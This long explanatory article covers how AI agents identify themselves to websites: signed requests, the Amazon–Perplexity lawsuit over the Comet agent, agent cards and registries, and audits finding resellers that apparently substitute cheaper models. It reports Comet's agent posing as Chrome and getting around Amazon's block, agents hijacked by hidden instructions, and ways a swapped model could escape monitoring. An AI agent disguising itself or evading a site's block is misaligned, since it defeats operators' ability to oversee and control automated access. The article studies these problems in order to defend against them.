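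Under Meunier and Major's draft, an operator of any size can sign requests without registering with anybody or first making an agreement with the site. The protocol gives sites no way to share their opinions of an agent with each other. The draft also cautions that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is automated, human or evasive, and that it gives a site no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

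However, the draft lets each site decide how to treat unsigned requests, and describes how a site can refuse a request and ask for a signature. It also lets a site hand the checking to a proxy, and Cloudflare runs proxies for many websites. If a few such companies do most of the checking, their default settings could matter more to a small operator than the openness of the standard. This is a reason to watch how companies use the protocol, but a weak reason to prefer user-agent lines, which sites and proxies already use to block agents.

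Meunier and Major accept that signing reduces anonymity, and say that an agent meant to stay unidentified should not use the protocol. They recommend that a key represent a company or role, never an individual, and that operators replace their keys from time to time to limit tracking.

A signed request reveals little about the user when the agent's operator has many customers. If thousands of people use Larkfield's agent, the shop learns from its signature only that the visitor is one of them. Someone who runs an agent from a personal domain has less protection, because two sites could compare records and find that the same person's agent had visited both. Replacing the key does not prevent this, since the protocol deliberately keeps the address the same so that sites can recognise a returning agent.

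### Amazon's complaint about Comet

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began before Comet existed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon's lawyer wrote that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents off Amazon until the companies reached terms. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's agent working inside customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Chrome. Perplexity refused to label the agent, so Amazon blocked it. According to the letter, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got around the block. Amazon sued in November 2025.

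In its complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon alleged that the agent "covertly poses as a human customer". It said it needed to know when an agent was at work because an agent inside a customer's account can see private data and spend money, and criminals could hijack one with instructions hidden in a web page. Kaba added that Comet might not choose the best price and did not let customers add a product to an upcoming delivery. In a public statement, Amazon compared Perplexity with food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part.

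Perplexity called the legal threat "bullying", according to Insurance Journal (2025). It later told the appeals court that its agent acted no differently from a person visiting the same site in a browser, as Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports. It also argued that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

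Amazon has a commercial reason to dislike such agents, because companies pay it to show their products high in its search results and an agent can ignore those placements. Educated Guesswork also doubts that security alone explains the lawsuit, since a hijacked agent is no worse than a hijacked browser, and Amazon doesn't seem to sue browser makers who are slow to fix serious flaws. But the risk to customers is real even if Amazon's motives are mixed.

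The best defence of the Chrome label is that other browsers also use it to stop sites from switching features off. That may explain why Comet first had it, but not why Perplexity kept it. Amazon had asked Perplexity to label the agent, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent line that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Web Bot Auth would remove the technical excuse, because an agent could send Chrome's line so that pages display properly and identify itself in its signature.

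### The injunction and its reversal

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon and did not accept the customers' permission as a substitute for Amazon's. Her order barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of the site and told Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected, according to Search Engine Journal. But higher and lower courts put the order on hold during the appeal, and Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that it never took effect.

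The main precedent was the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures showed people updates from several social networks in one place, and its users had given it permission to use their Facebook accounts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court still allowed Facebook to withdraw the company's access, and held that continuing after a warning letter broke the federal anti-hacking law. If Perplexity was in the same position as Power Ventures, its customers' permission was not enough.

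When the Ninth Circuit reversed Chesney on 4 August, it distinguished the older case without overruling it. The earlier judges had focused on permission and largely assumed that Power Ventures was the one using Facebook's computers. In Comet's case, the judges asked who was using Amazon's computers and decided it was the customer. They also worried that Amazon's reading of a criminal law could make customers criminals for using an agent. Courts generally resolve doubts about such laws in favour of the accused.

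At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that the customer could not be the only one using the site, because cutting Comet's connection to Perplexity's servers would stop the purchase at once. This shows that the agent depends on Perplexity, but almost any online service depends on its provider in the same way. Educated Guesswork adds that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's own computer. The agent would then keep working if the connection were cut, and Amazon would probably still object.

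Educated Guesswork also gives an example that points the other way: a company could use its browser to send requests that the customer never asked for, and these would still come from the customer's computer. The court's distinction is therefore clear but shallow, since it depends largely on which machine contacts the shop, and that is weak evidence of who decided what to buy. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects judges in later cases to look more closely at how much the software company does. They might treat the company as the one acting once its role passes some point that nobody has yet defined.

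### Must an agent identify itself?

The Ninth Circuit concluded that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, so whether Comet's Chrome label was deceptive did not matter under the anti-hacking laws. The court therefore did not decide whether an agent must identify itself as an agent. In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service that its users accept.

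Those terms already require agents to identify themselves, so Amazon might try to enforce them against customers. That would be awkward, because Ms Okafor probably doesn't know what her browser puts in its user-agent line. Goldman warns that people could face serious legal risk if they had to confirm their permission to use every site they visit, but he also acknowledges that Amazon had made its wishes perfectly clear. The ruling does not settle whether Amazon could hold Perplexity itself to those terms.

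Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, trespass and unfair competition among the claims a site might still bring against an AI company. Such claims can succeed even when an anti-hacking claim looks weak. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit ruled that hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not broken the anti-hacking law. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

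Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its August ruling, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The rest of the lawsuit remained with the district court.

Web Bot Auth would not have prevented the dispute. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be welcome, so a signature would only have made the agent easier to block. Amazon could not refuse every unsigned request without losing its human customers, because their browsers don't normally sign either. Operators are more likely to sign if sites offer identified agents something in return, such as access that unknown software doesn't get.

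## Agent cards and registries: who vouches for an agent's description

A shop can learn from a signed request which domain an agent's operator controls, but not what the agent does, how often it will visit or whom to contact about a problem. Operators can supply these details in an agent card, a file that other software reads automatically. But operators write their own cards, so researchers have proposed several ways for someone else to confirm the details.

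### Cards in the Agent2Agent protocol

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 so that agents from different companies could give each other work. Suppose Larkfield's agent has found two kettles for Ms Okafor and needs a courier. A courier company publishes a card for its agent, which arranges deliveries. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, a card identifies the agent, describes its abilities, and gives its address and the login method it requires.

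Larkfield's agent needs only the courier's domain to find its A2A card, because every card is stored in the same place on its domain, in a file called agent-card.json within a folder reserved for such files. The agent downloads the card, looks for a suitable skill, such as "book a collection", and sends its request to the address listed in the card. The file was called agent.json until July 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, so older programs may still look for the old name.

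specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields: the agent's name, description and version, its addresses, its technical capabilities, the formats it accepts and returns, and its skills. The provider's name is optional, so a card can be complete without naming a company. None of the listed fields is for the model. Storyteq, a software company that uses A2A, tells developers not to expect one in its agents' cards.

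Signatures are optional too. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, explains that without one, someone could alter or replace the courier's card to divert requests to another computer, remove a login requirement or add skills the agent doesn't have. A signature lets Larkfield's software detect such changes if it knows which key belongs to the courier. The courier's web certificate already protects a card that comes straight from its site, so a signature helps most when the card is a copy from elsewhere, such as a directory of agents. Developers using AG2 have to turn on card signing and signature checking separately.

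### The Signature Agent Card

Websites need different details about the agents that visit them. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose a card to accompany Web Bot Auth signatures. Two of them work for Cloudflare and one for Amazon. Their draft, dated 27 October, is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted.

Larkfield's card could include the agent's name and logo, a contact address, the location of its public keys and the user-agent line it normally sends. Larkfield could also state that the agent visits pages when a user asks, that its purpose is shopping, and that it makes at most two requests a second. Another field covers whether the agent obeys robots.txt, the file where a site's owner lists pages that automated visitors should avoid. Nearly all the fields are optional, and again there is no field for the model.

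A shop can get the card's address from the agent's request, from a registry or directly from Larkfield. The shop's software downloads the card and checks that the address in it exactly matches the one it used, so a copy of Larkfield's card on another domain fails this check. It then fetches the public keys. Guerreiro and colleagues want each key to come with a signature showing that its owner agreed to the listing. Otherwise, an operator could list someone else's key and take credit for another agent's requests.

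An impostor can still publish a new card on its own domain and call its agent "Larkfield Assistant". Guerreiro and colleagues warn that a valid card shows only that whoever controls the address published it, and that sites must not treat the card as a verified description of the agent's behaviour.

### Nobody else confirms the description

Otsuka and colleagues pointed out in April 2026 that with A2A cards, no third party confirms where an agent's model came from, how its maker trained it or whether the agent behaves as described. An operator can therefore publish any card it likes. The model cards that AI companies publish don't solve the problem, because nothing cryptographically ties a running model to the document that describes it.

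An agent with a genuine identity can still do harm by making false claims about its skills. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent could use its card to win most of the work that other agents hand out.

### AgentDID: credentials from an outside issuer

Xu and colleagues propose that independent issuers, such as auditors, check an agent's claims and sign credentials for it. The operator first creates a decentralised identifier, an ID tied to a key pair. The operator then registers it on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, without needing permission from a central registrar. The operator keeps one private key for changing the record and gives the agent another for everyday signing, so someone who steals the agent's key cannot take over the identifier.

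The issuer then checks who runs the agent, tries out its tools and gives it standard tests. To check the model, the issuer looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model's maker has built into the model's text. The issuer sends a new prompt and runs a public detector on the answer.

When the agent later visits a shop, the shop's software sends it a random number. The agent signs this number together with its credentials. The software checks the signature and confirms that the issuer is on the shop's list of trusted issuers and that the credentials belong to this agent and have not expired. It can also set a small task, such as summarising a text and calculating its hash, to see whether the agent is working properly.

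Xu and colleagues tried this on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Across 100 registrations, each took about 15 seconds and would have cost $0.88 at average prices for the year to November 2025. A full check between two agents took about 13.5 seconds, and this hardly changed when 50 pairs ran checks at once. The steady timing is encouraging, but 50 pairs are far fewer than the "millions of AI agents" the design is meant for, and 13.5 seconds is a long time to wait for a shop's page.

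The evidence about models is weaker, because Xu and colleagues report no test of the watermark check. The check would work only for models whose makers add a watermark and publish a detector. It would also show only which model answered the issuer that day, and Larkfield could switch to a cheaper one after getting the credential. The method's security proof assumes that issuers do their job correctly, and shops have to decide which issuers to trust, even though the paper's title calls the method "trustless".

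### Recording a hash of the model

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording an agent's identifier, owner and permissions on a blockchain, along with a hash of its model. A model is stored as a large file of numbers, and changing any of them changes the hash. Anyone who has the file can therefore check whether it is the registered model by calculating its hash and comparing it with the recorded one.

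But a shop receives only the agent's answers, not the model file, so it cannot calculate the hash. If Larkfield registers an expensive model and then runs a cheap one, the hash still identifies the registered file, but Larkfield is no longer using that file. Sending the hash with every request would not help, because Larkfield's software could copy it from the register without loading the model. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recheck the hash on a live agent, since operators do not disclose the model file after deployment.

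A hash also doesn't show how models are related. Any further training changes the hash, so a registered hash of Composer 2 would not have revealed that Cursor started from Kimi. Agents that use the same release of a model all have the same hash, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

Ramil and colleagues therefore add a check on behaviour. In their worked example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alarm if a response time differs from 200 milliseconds by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds triggers the alarm, while 230 does not. A slow network could also trigger it, and a substitute model with similar speed and refusal rates would escape notice.

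The paper proves that the system detects a swapped model if the swap changes some monitored measure by more than the permitted amount. The proof is valid, but its practical value depends on how often real swaps cause changes that large, and the paper reports no experiment that tests this.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure: each organisation certifies its own agents

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose that each organisation run a certificate authority for its own agents. Organisations that want to work together exchange their authorities' public keys. Each authority can vouch only for its own organisation's agents, which prevents a problem that can occur with web certificates, where a careless authority certifies an impostor as somebody else.

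The authority can also record the agent's approved model, tools and standing instructions in its credential. With each request, the computer running the agent then sends a signed report of what it is currently running, and the receiver compares the report with the credential.

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents doing university office work such as admissions and financial aid. They tested 14 kinds of attack on two of these organisations. They planned 75 trials per attack, with five wordings each tried three times on each of five models. Five models judged whether each attack had been stopped, though four of them were also being tested.

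| Measure | Without ATI | With ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped, all 14 kinds | 43% | 84% |
| Attacks stopped, the 11 kinds measured at every stage | 40% | 80% |
| Swapped model stopped | 0% | 100% |
| Hidden instructions in data stopped | 51% | 52% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 91% | 92% |

The 11-attack figures are safer to use because Nguyen and Husain inferred some results for the other three attacks from how the checks should work. The checks added about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model usually takes to answer. They made no real difference to attacks that hid instructions in the data an agent reads, since an agent with the right identity and model can still follow those instructions.

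The apparently decisive result for swapped models came from an easy test. The whole simulation ran as one program, which could look up directly which model was about to run, and each organisation checked only its own agent. Nguyen and Husain have released a separate software package that lets an organisation check another's agent through signed reports, but their results do not come from it.

Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised computer could send a false report. Larkfield would control the authority, the credential and the computer that writes the report, so ATI is better suited to catching an intruder who changes Larkfield's model than to catching Larkfield itself. A signed statement from the processor could make false reports harder to send, but they did not build that part.

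### Permission to act for someone

A shop could know exactly which model an agent uses without knowing whether Ms Okafor agreed to the purchase. Delegation tokens address that question. RFC 8693, a 2020 internet standard for exchanging access tokens, includes a format for them.

Larkfield's agent sends its own credential and Ms Okafor's token to an authorisation server, the computer that issues access tokens. The server returns a new token with Ms Okafor in the "sub" (subject) field and the agent in the "act" (actor) field, but no information about the model. If the agent reused Ms Okafor's token instead, the shop would see only Ms Okafor.

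If Ms Okafor is not online, the server can send an approval request to her phone, using a method from the OpenID Foundation. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with agents that act on their own, because a person can approve only so many requests.

Delegation gets harder when Larkfield's agent passes part of the job to the courier's agent. Each handover should narrow the permission. If Ms Okafor allowed $100 for kitchenware and its delivery, Larkfield's agent might pass on permission to spend $15, and only on delivery. RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier agents in the chain, but only for information. Otsuka and colleagues add that services have no shared vocabulary for permissions, so software cannot reliably tell whether "household goods" is broader than "kitchenware".

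Ms Okafor also needs a way to withdraw permission. In the worked example by Ramil and colleagues, an owner lets an agent trade for 30 days, but any trade above $10,000 must wait about 13 minutes. The blockchain takes about four minutes to register a withdrawal of permission, so an owner who acts promptly can stop a large trade the agent has already submitted.

### Standards bodies and "know your agent" products

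Much of the OpenID Foundation's work on agents concerns permission. The FIDO Alliance's FIDO2 standard lets people log in with a key pair instead of a password, but Xu and colleagues point out that it was designed for people and devices. NIST's concept paper covers agent identity more broadly, including ways to prove afterwards which agent took an action. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative to develop agent standards that work across systems. The concept paper offered no guidance on implementation when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April.

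According to Otsuka and colleagues, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency advised organisations in October 2025 to keep a registry of trusted agents and use short-lived tokens. Its guidance also bars agents from passing privileges to each other without explicit authorisation.

Companies are introducing their own checks before common standards exist. Visa and others are piloting "know-your-agent" controls, named after the "know your customer" checks that banks make. The identity company Vouched sells such checks for software, while HUMAN Security helps websites distinguish authorised agents from malicious bots. Otsuka and colleagues found that the products they surveyed used incompatible credentials and different roots of trust. An operator might therefore have to pass several checks to reach several shops.

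### Central and decentralised registries

The proposals give different people the job of issuing, monitoring and withdrawing claims, and they place different burdens on small operators.

| Proposal | Who makes the claim about the model | Who might notice a false claim | How it is withdrawn | What a small operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature Agent Card | Nobody | Nobody, as there is no claim | The operator changes the card, or a registry removes it | A file on its own website |
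| AgentDID | An outside issuer | The issuer, when it tests the agent | The credential expires | A blockchain fee and an issuer willing to test it |
| Model hash | The operator, possibly with an issuer's signature | Anyone monitoring behaviour, if the swap changes it enough | The owner can withdraw the agent's permissions | A blockchain fee and regular monitoring |
| ATI | The operator's own authority | The receiver, if the computer's report is honest | Each organisation keeps its own list | Its own authority and an agreement with each partner |

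ATI's agreements would be hard to scale. Eight organisations that all want to deal with each other need 28 pairs of key exchanges, but a thousand need 499,500. Each organisation also keeps its own list of revoked agents, and Nguyen and Husain did not build a way to distribute these lists.

A central registry would spare shops this work by giving them one list to consult. Its staff could check company documents, and removing a dishonest operator would take effect at every shop that used the list. Small shops would benefit most because they have little capacity to judge issuers themselves. But the registry would also decide who could do business, and its fees and paperwork would most burden someone running a single agent. Otsuka and colleagues list a "two-tiered web" among the main risks of OpenID's approach, presumably meaning one where recognised agents get better access than others.

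In a decentralised system, anyone can create an identifier and keep it when an agent moves to another host. Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar poorly suits agents that operators copy and retire within moments on platforms that don't trust each other. Xu and colleagues add that a central service could become a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

A decentralised identifier is good evidence that a returning agent still holds the same key, but poor evidence of who is behind the agent. Ramil and colleagues rely on registration fees to discourage fraudsters from creating identities in bulk. At the price Xu and colleagues estimated, a thousand identities would cost $880, which a fraudster might easily recover. Ramil and colleagues also accept that their system cannot force a pseudonymous owner to pay for damage, beyond any money locked up in advance.

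The two approaches differ less in practice than they seem to. AgentDID still needs lists of trusted issuers, and if most shops used the same list, whoever compiled it would have much of a central registry's power.

Guerreiro and colleagues' proposal falls in between. Their registry is a plain list of addresses that anyone can publish, for instance on GitHub, and a shop could use several. In principle, that makes it easy for small operators to take part. But the draft has no rules about whom a registry must accept or how an operator can appeal against removal. Registries can also be private, so an operator might not find out that a registry has left it off the list.

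Either kind of registry can work reasonably well for identifying operators, because an outsider can check company records and control of a domain. Outsiders cannot directly check which model an operator is running on its own computers, so customers and researchers have tried to identify it by testing its answers.

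## The audit of resellers that claim to serve GPT-5 and Gemini

Anyone who buys GPT-5 through a reseller gets answers through the reseller's computers and can't see which model wrote them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (March 2026, later revised), by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, compared three such resellers with the official services. The researchers tested eight models at each reseller. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers looked more like another model's than the advertised model's.

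### Shadow APIs in published research

An API lets programs send requests to a service. Zhang and colleagues use the term "shadow API" for a third-party service that gives indirect access to another company's models, including in regions the company does not serve. OpenAI, for example, does not offer direct access in China, Russia or Iran. People also use shadow APIs because they want a lower price or have trouble paying the official service.

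Reselling access to AI models is a busy trade in China. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of one Beijing office building as saying that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Anthropic's Claude. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, reports that the Ministry of State Security warned in June 2026 that some resellers pass off low-grade models as premium ones.

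To find shadow APIs that researchers use, Zhang and colleagues started with papers from two large AI conferences in 2024. Of 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used language models through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for the web addresses in that code, which led to more projects and addresses, and repeated the search until nothing new turned up. They found 17 shadow APIs and 187 papers that used them. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers.

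The search could find only papers with public code, so the true number is probably higher. The figure of 21 out of 92 better indicates how common the practice was, though only at two conferences. Zhang and colleagues did not name the papers, and they note that when most of the papers appeared, no norm required researchers to check an API. Fifteen of the 17 services had individual operators whose identity nobody could verify, and four of the 17 have since closed.

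### Why asking the model its name is poor evidence

Asking a model what it is can give a wrong answer. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), by Li, Zhuang and colleagues, found that seven of the 27 models it examined misstated their identity. When users asked Google's Gemini-Pro in Chinese, it answered that it was Wenxin, a model made by the Chinese company Baidu. OpenAI's GPT-4 called itself GPT-3. After comparing the models' answers more broadly, the researchers concluded that the errors came from hallucination, not from companies secretly reusing a competitor's model.

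A model has no way to check which model it is, so its answer depends on its training text and on any instructions from its operator, who can tell it to give any name. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) explain in *LLMmap* that many developers train their models partly on text written by other models, usually OpenAI's, and that their models pick up the other models' names from it. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for instance, said it was GPT-4. Only one of the models they tested gave its exact version.

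Models that misidentify their developer also tend to name the same few companies. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that misstated their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Resellers would most like to advertise models from these same companies. If an endpoint sold as GPT-5 names OpenAI as its developer, that is therefore very little evidence that it serves GPT-5.

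### LLMmap: finding the nearest known model

Zhang and colleagues used two tests based on how a model answers other questions. Pasquini and colleagues designed the first, LLMmap, to help security testers identify which model an application uses. LLMmap sends eight questions, and a small neural network turns the questions and answers into a fingerprint of 384 numbers. During training, the network learned to produce similar fingerprints for the same model under different instructions and settings, and dissimilar fingerprints for different models. The software then names the model in its reference set with the nearest fingerprint.

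In this form, LLMmap correctly identified models used in its training 91% of the time, and models that Pasquini and colleagues added to the reference set only after training 81% of the time. A version that only chooses among 42 known models was right 95.3% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues expanded the reference set from 42 models to 60. Because LLMmap returns the nearest model even when none is close, they also checked the distance to that model's stored fingerprint. The official GPT-5-mini was on average 14.57 units from its own fingerprint, since answers vary from one run to the next. At one reseller the distance was 18.63, which is 1.28 times the official distance. The researchers treated any ratio above 1.25 as a warning.

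### Model Equality Testing: comparing two sets of answers

The second test checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities. It doesn't require a list of candidate models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers position by position.

Suppose an auditor asks for a three-letter word. The official model answers "cat" twice, and the reseller answers "cot" twice. Two answers from the same source match in 3 positions, while an official answer and a reseller answer match in 2. The score adds the average number of matching positions within each source and subtracts twice the average between the sources, which gives 3 + 3 − (2 × 2) = 2. If all four answers were "cat", the score would be 3 + 3 − (2 × 3) = 0.

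To see whether a score could be due to chance, the auditor can pool the answers, split them at random many times and recalculate the score for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits score as high as the real one, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the sets come from the same distribution. Four answers are far too few for this test. Gao and colleagues used an average of ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts.

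In the summer of 2024, researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider). Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the model files Meta had published. The providers were established companies, including Amazon and Perplexity. A provider could fail the test while still serving the right model, for example if it stored the model's numbers less precisely to save money. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

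Gao and colleagues used Meta's published files as a fixed reference. OpenAI and Google do not publish the files for GPT-5 or Gemini, so an auditor has to compare a reseller's responses with those of the official API, which may change.

### Eleven wrong matches

Zhang and colleagues tested the resellers between September and December 2025 and called them A, E and H to keep them anonymous. The table shows which model LLMmap found nearest to each endpoint.

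| Model advertised | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Correct |
| GPT-5-mini | Correct, but distant | Correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Correct |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Correct, but distant | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
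| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Correct, but distant | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model, and three more (12.5%) matched the right one but at a suspicious distance. Model Equality Testing found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons, which covered up to four sets of questions for each endpoint. Reseller A differed from the official service in 19 of its 22 comparisons, H in 14 and E in 7.

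The most alarming result was on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Google's own Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly, while the resellers' versions averaged about 37%. In the first run at reseller A, Google's model was right and the reseller's was wrong on 619 of the 1,273 questions, while the reverse was true on only 22. Anyone using this endpoint for research on medical AI would have badly underestimated Google's model.

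A substitution can also be hard to detect on some benchmarks. The model that Reseller H offered as GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, so Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen directly. Qwen scored 42.93% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against 44.61% for the official GPT-4o-mini. The difference was larger on competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini 14.44%.

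### Results that do not fit together

Gemini-2.5-flash had the worst collapse in accuracy, yet LLMmap identified it correctly at all three resellers, and the distance was suspicious only at reseller A. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model but reduced its "thinking" before answering, which would save money and might not change its fingerprint. Running Google's own version with less thinking would test this.

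The three resellers also scored nearly the same in the first run, each answering between 466 and 475 of the 1,273 questions correctly. Three separate substitutions would be unlikely to produce such similar scores. A better explanation is that the resellers shared a supplier or that all three handled some setting differently from Google. Zhang and colleagues say accuracy figures alone cannot establish the cause.

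Only four of the 11 wrong matches were with small models from unrelated developers, the kind of swap expected of a dishonest reseller. Three were with other DeepSeek models, and four were with a larger or newer model from the same company as the one advertised. Reseller H charged $2.18 per million output tokens for GPT-5-mini, but LLMmap matched its answers to GPT-5, for which OpenAI charges $10, so a reseller paying OpenAI's price would lose money on every answer.

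Some resellers do not pay by the token. 中国新闻周刊 interviewed one who shared a single account among dozens of customers a day, and the larger model might cost such a business no more. LLMmap may also have confused two related models. Pasquini and colleagues found that it was least accurate on a Llama model, and that most of its errors there came from mistaking that model for ones other developers had built from it.

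The results for GPT-5 at resellers A and E are the hardest to explain. LLMmap matched both endpoints to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but their scores in competition mathematics were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's. Zhang and colleagues reply that a substitute can keep up with the advertised model on standard tests, but this is unconvincing here because their own small substitute, Qwen, fell furthest behind in mathematics. The matches were also poor, at distances of 20.88 and 23.50, whereas official GPT-5 was 13.14 from its stored fingerprint. These endpoints more likely used a capable model missing from the reference set, sent requests to several models, or changed GPT-5's answers in some way.

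Passing the equality test was also weak evidence that a reseller served the model it claimed to. Gemini-2.5-pro at reseller A passed the test on the competition mathematics questions, though its accuracy on them was 40 percentage points below Google's. Its fingerprint was exactly as close a match as the official one.

### How often a flag would be right

Outsiders don't know which models the resellers were running, so Zhang and colleagues checked their tests on six endpoints of their own. Three served the advertised model, and the other three served GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-flash as Gemini-2.0-flash, and DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-Reasoner.

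| Test | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.67% | 18.67% |

These are good results, but the researchers chose substitutions that the audit had already suggested, and all the substitutes were in LLMmap's reference set. The error rates could be higher for a model outside that set or for a genuine model given extra instructions.

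Even with these error rates, the chance that a flagged endpoint is a substitute depends on how common substitution is. Suppose an auditor runs LLMmap on 10,000 endpoints and one in ten is a substitute. LLMmap flags 950 of the 1,000 substitutes and 270 of the 9,000 honest endpoints, so about 78% of the flagged endpoints are substitutes (950 out of 1,220). If only one in a hundred is a substitute, it flags 95 of the 100 substitutes and 297 of the 9,900 honest endpoints, so only about 24% of the flagged endpoints are substitutes (95 out of 392).

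False flags are less of a concern for the three resellers in the audit than for someone who checks a reputable provider and gets a single flag. If all 24 endpoints had served the models they claimed to, a 3% error rate would have produced fewer than one false flag on average, but LLMmap flagged 11. That is strong evidence that something was wrong with many of them, provided the error rate measured on the researchers' own endpoints also applies to real resellers.

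If the errors of LLMmap and Model Equality Testing are independent, only about 1% of substitutes would pass both tests, but about 7.5% of endpoints serving the claimed model would fail at least one. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to avoid an endpoint that fails any one of four checks, including these two. This is sensible for someone choosing where to run an experiment, because a false alarm only means using another service, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a company of fraud.

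The auditors prefer that researchers use the official API, and also suggest running open models on researchers' own computers or on hardware that can attest to what it runs. They advise anyone who still uses a reseller to repeat the tests during the experiment and publish the endpoint's address and the dates. Testing only at the start isn't enough, because all 17 services often changed suppliers without properly telling customers. Some other resellers now display badges that read "model verification passed".

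### A mismatch is not proof of deceit

Zhang and colleagues treat lower accuracy, a failed equality test or erratic response times as showing that an endpoint is inconsistent with the official one, but not which model is behind it. They use the term "deceptive model claim" when a reseller sells an endpoint under one model's name and its fingerprint matches another. They also made their wording more cautious when they revised the study, from claiming "concrete evidence of model substitution" to describing the fingerprints as "consistent with model substitution".

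Even a correct fingerprint match would not show who switched the model or who knew about it. Reseller E draws on more than 54 suppliers and labels the origins of some as undisclosed. Zhang and colleagues chose endpoints that E labelled as official, but E may have been repeating what a supplier told it. The researchers did not contact the resellers, because a warning could have changed the behaviour they were measuring, so the study does not include the resellers' explanations.

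### Twenty relays in late 2026

A November 2026 study by Wu, Zhao and colleagues, *What the Middleman Delivers*, took a different approach and drew more cautious conclusions. They tested 20 resellers (which they call "relays") offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They included only services that had an English interface and took credit cards or PayPal, so their sample leaves out many services that Chinese customers use.

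The audit built on *KBF* (2026), a test that uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. For each model, it used 25 questions that the official model usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually failed. It asked each question five times and flagged a reseller if its share of correct answers differed enough from the official model's. It flagged seven of the ten low-price resellers for at least one model, and two of the ten that charged the official price or more.

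A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if price made no difference, so it isn't a clear warning about cheap relays. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy, and said this refuted the idea that more expensive resellers are more faithful. But with only 24 endpoints, they could easily have missed a link. Neither study settles whether price matters, though both show that paying full price doesn't guarantee faithful service. One relay in the November study charged the official price for Opus 5 and answered 77.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 96.8% for Anthropic's own service.

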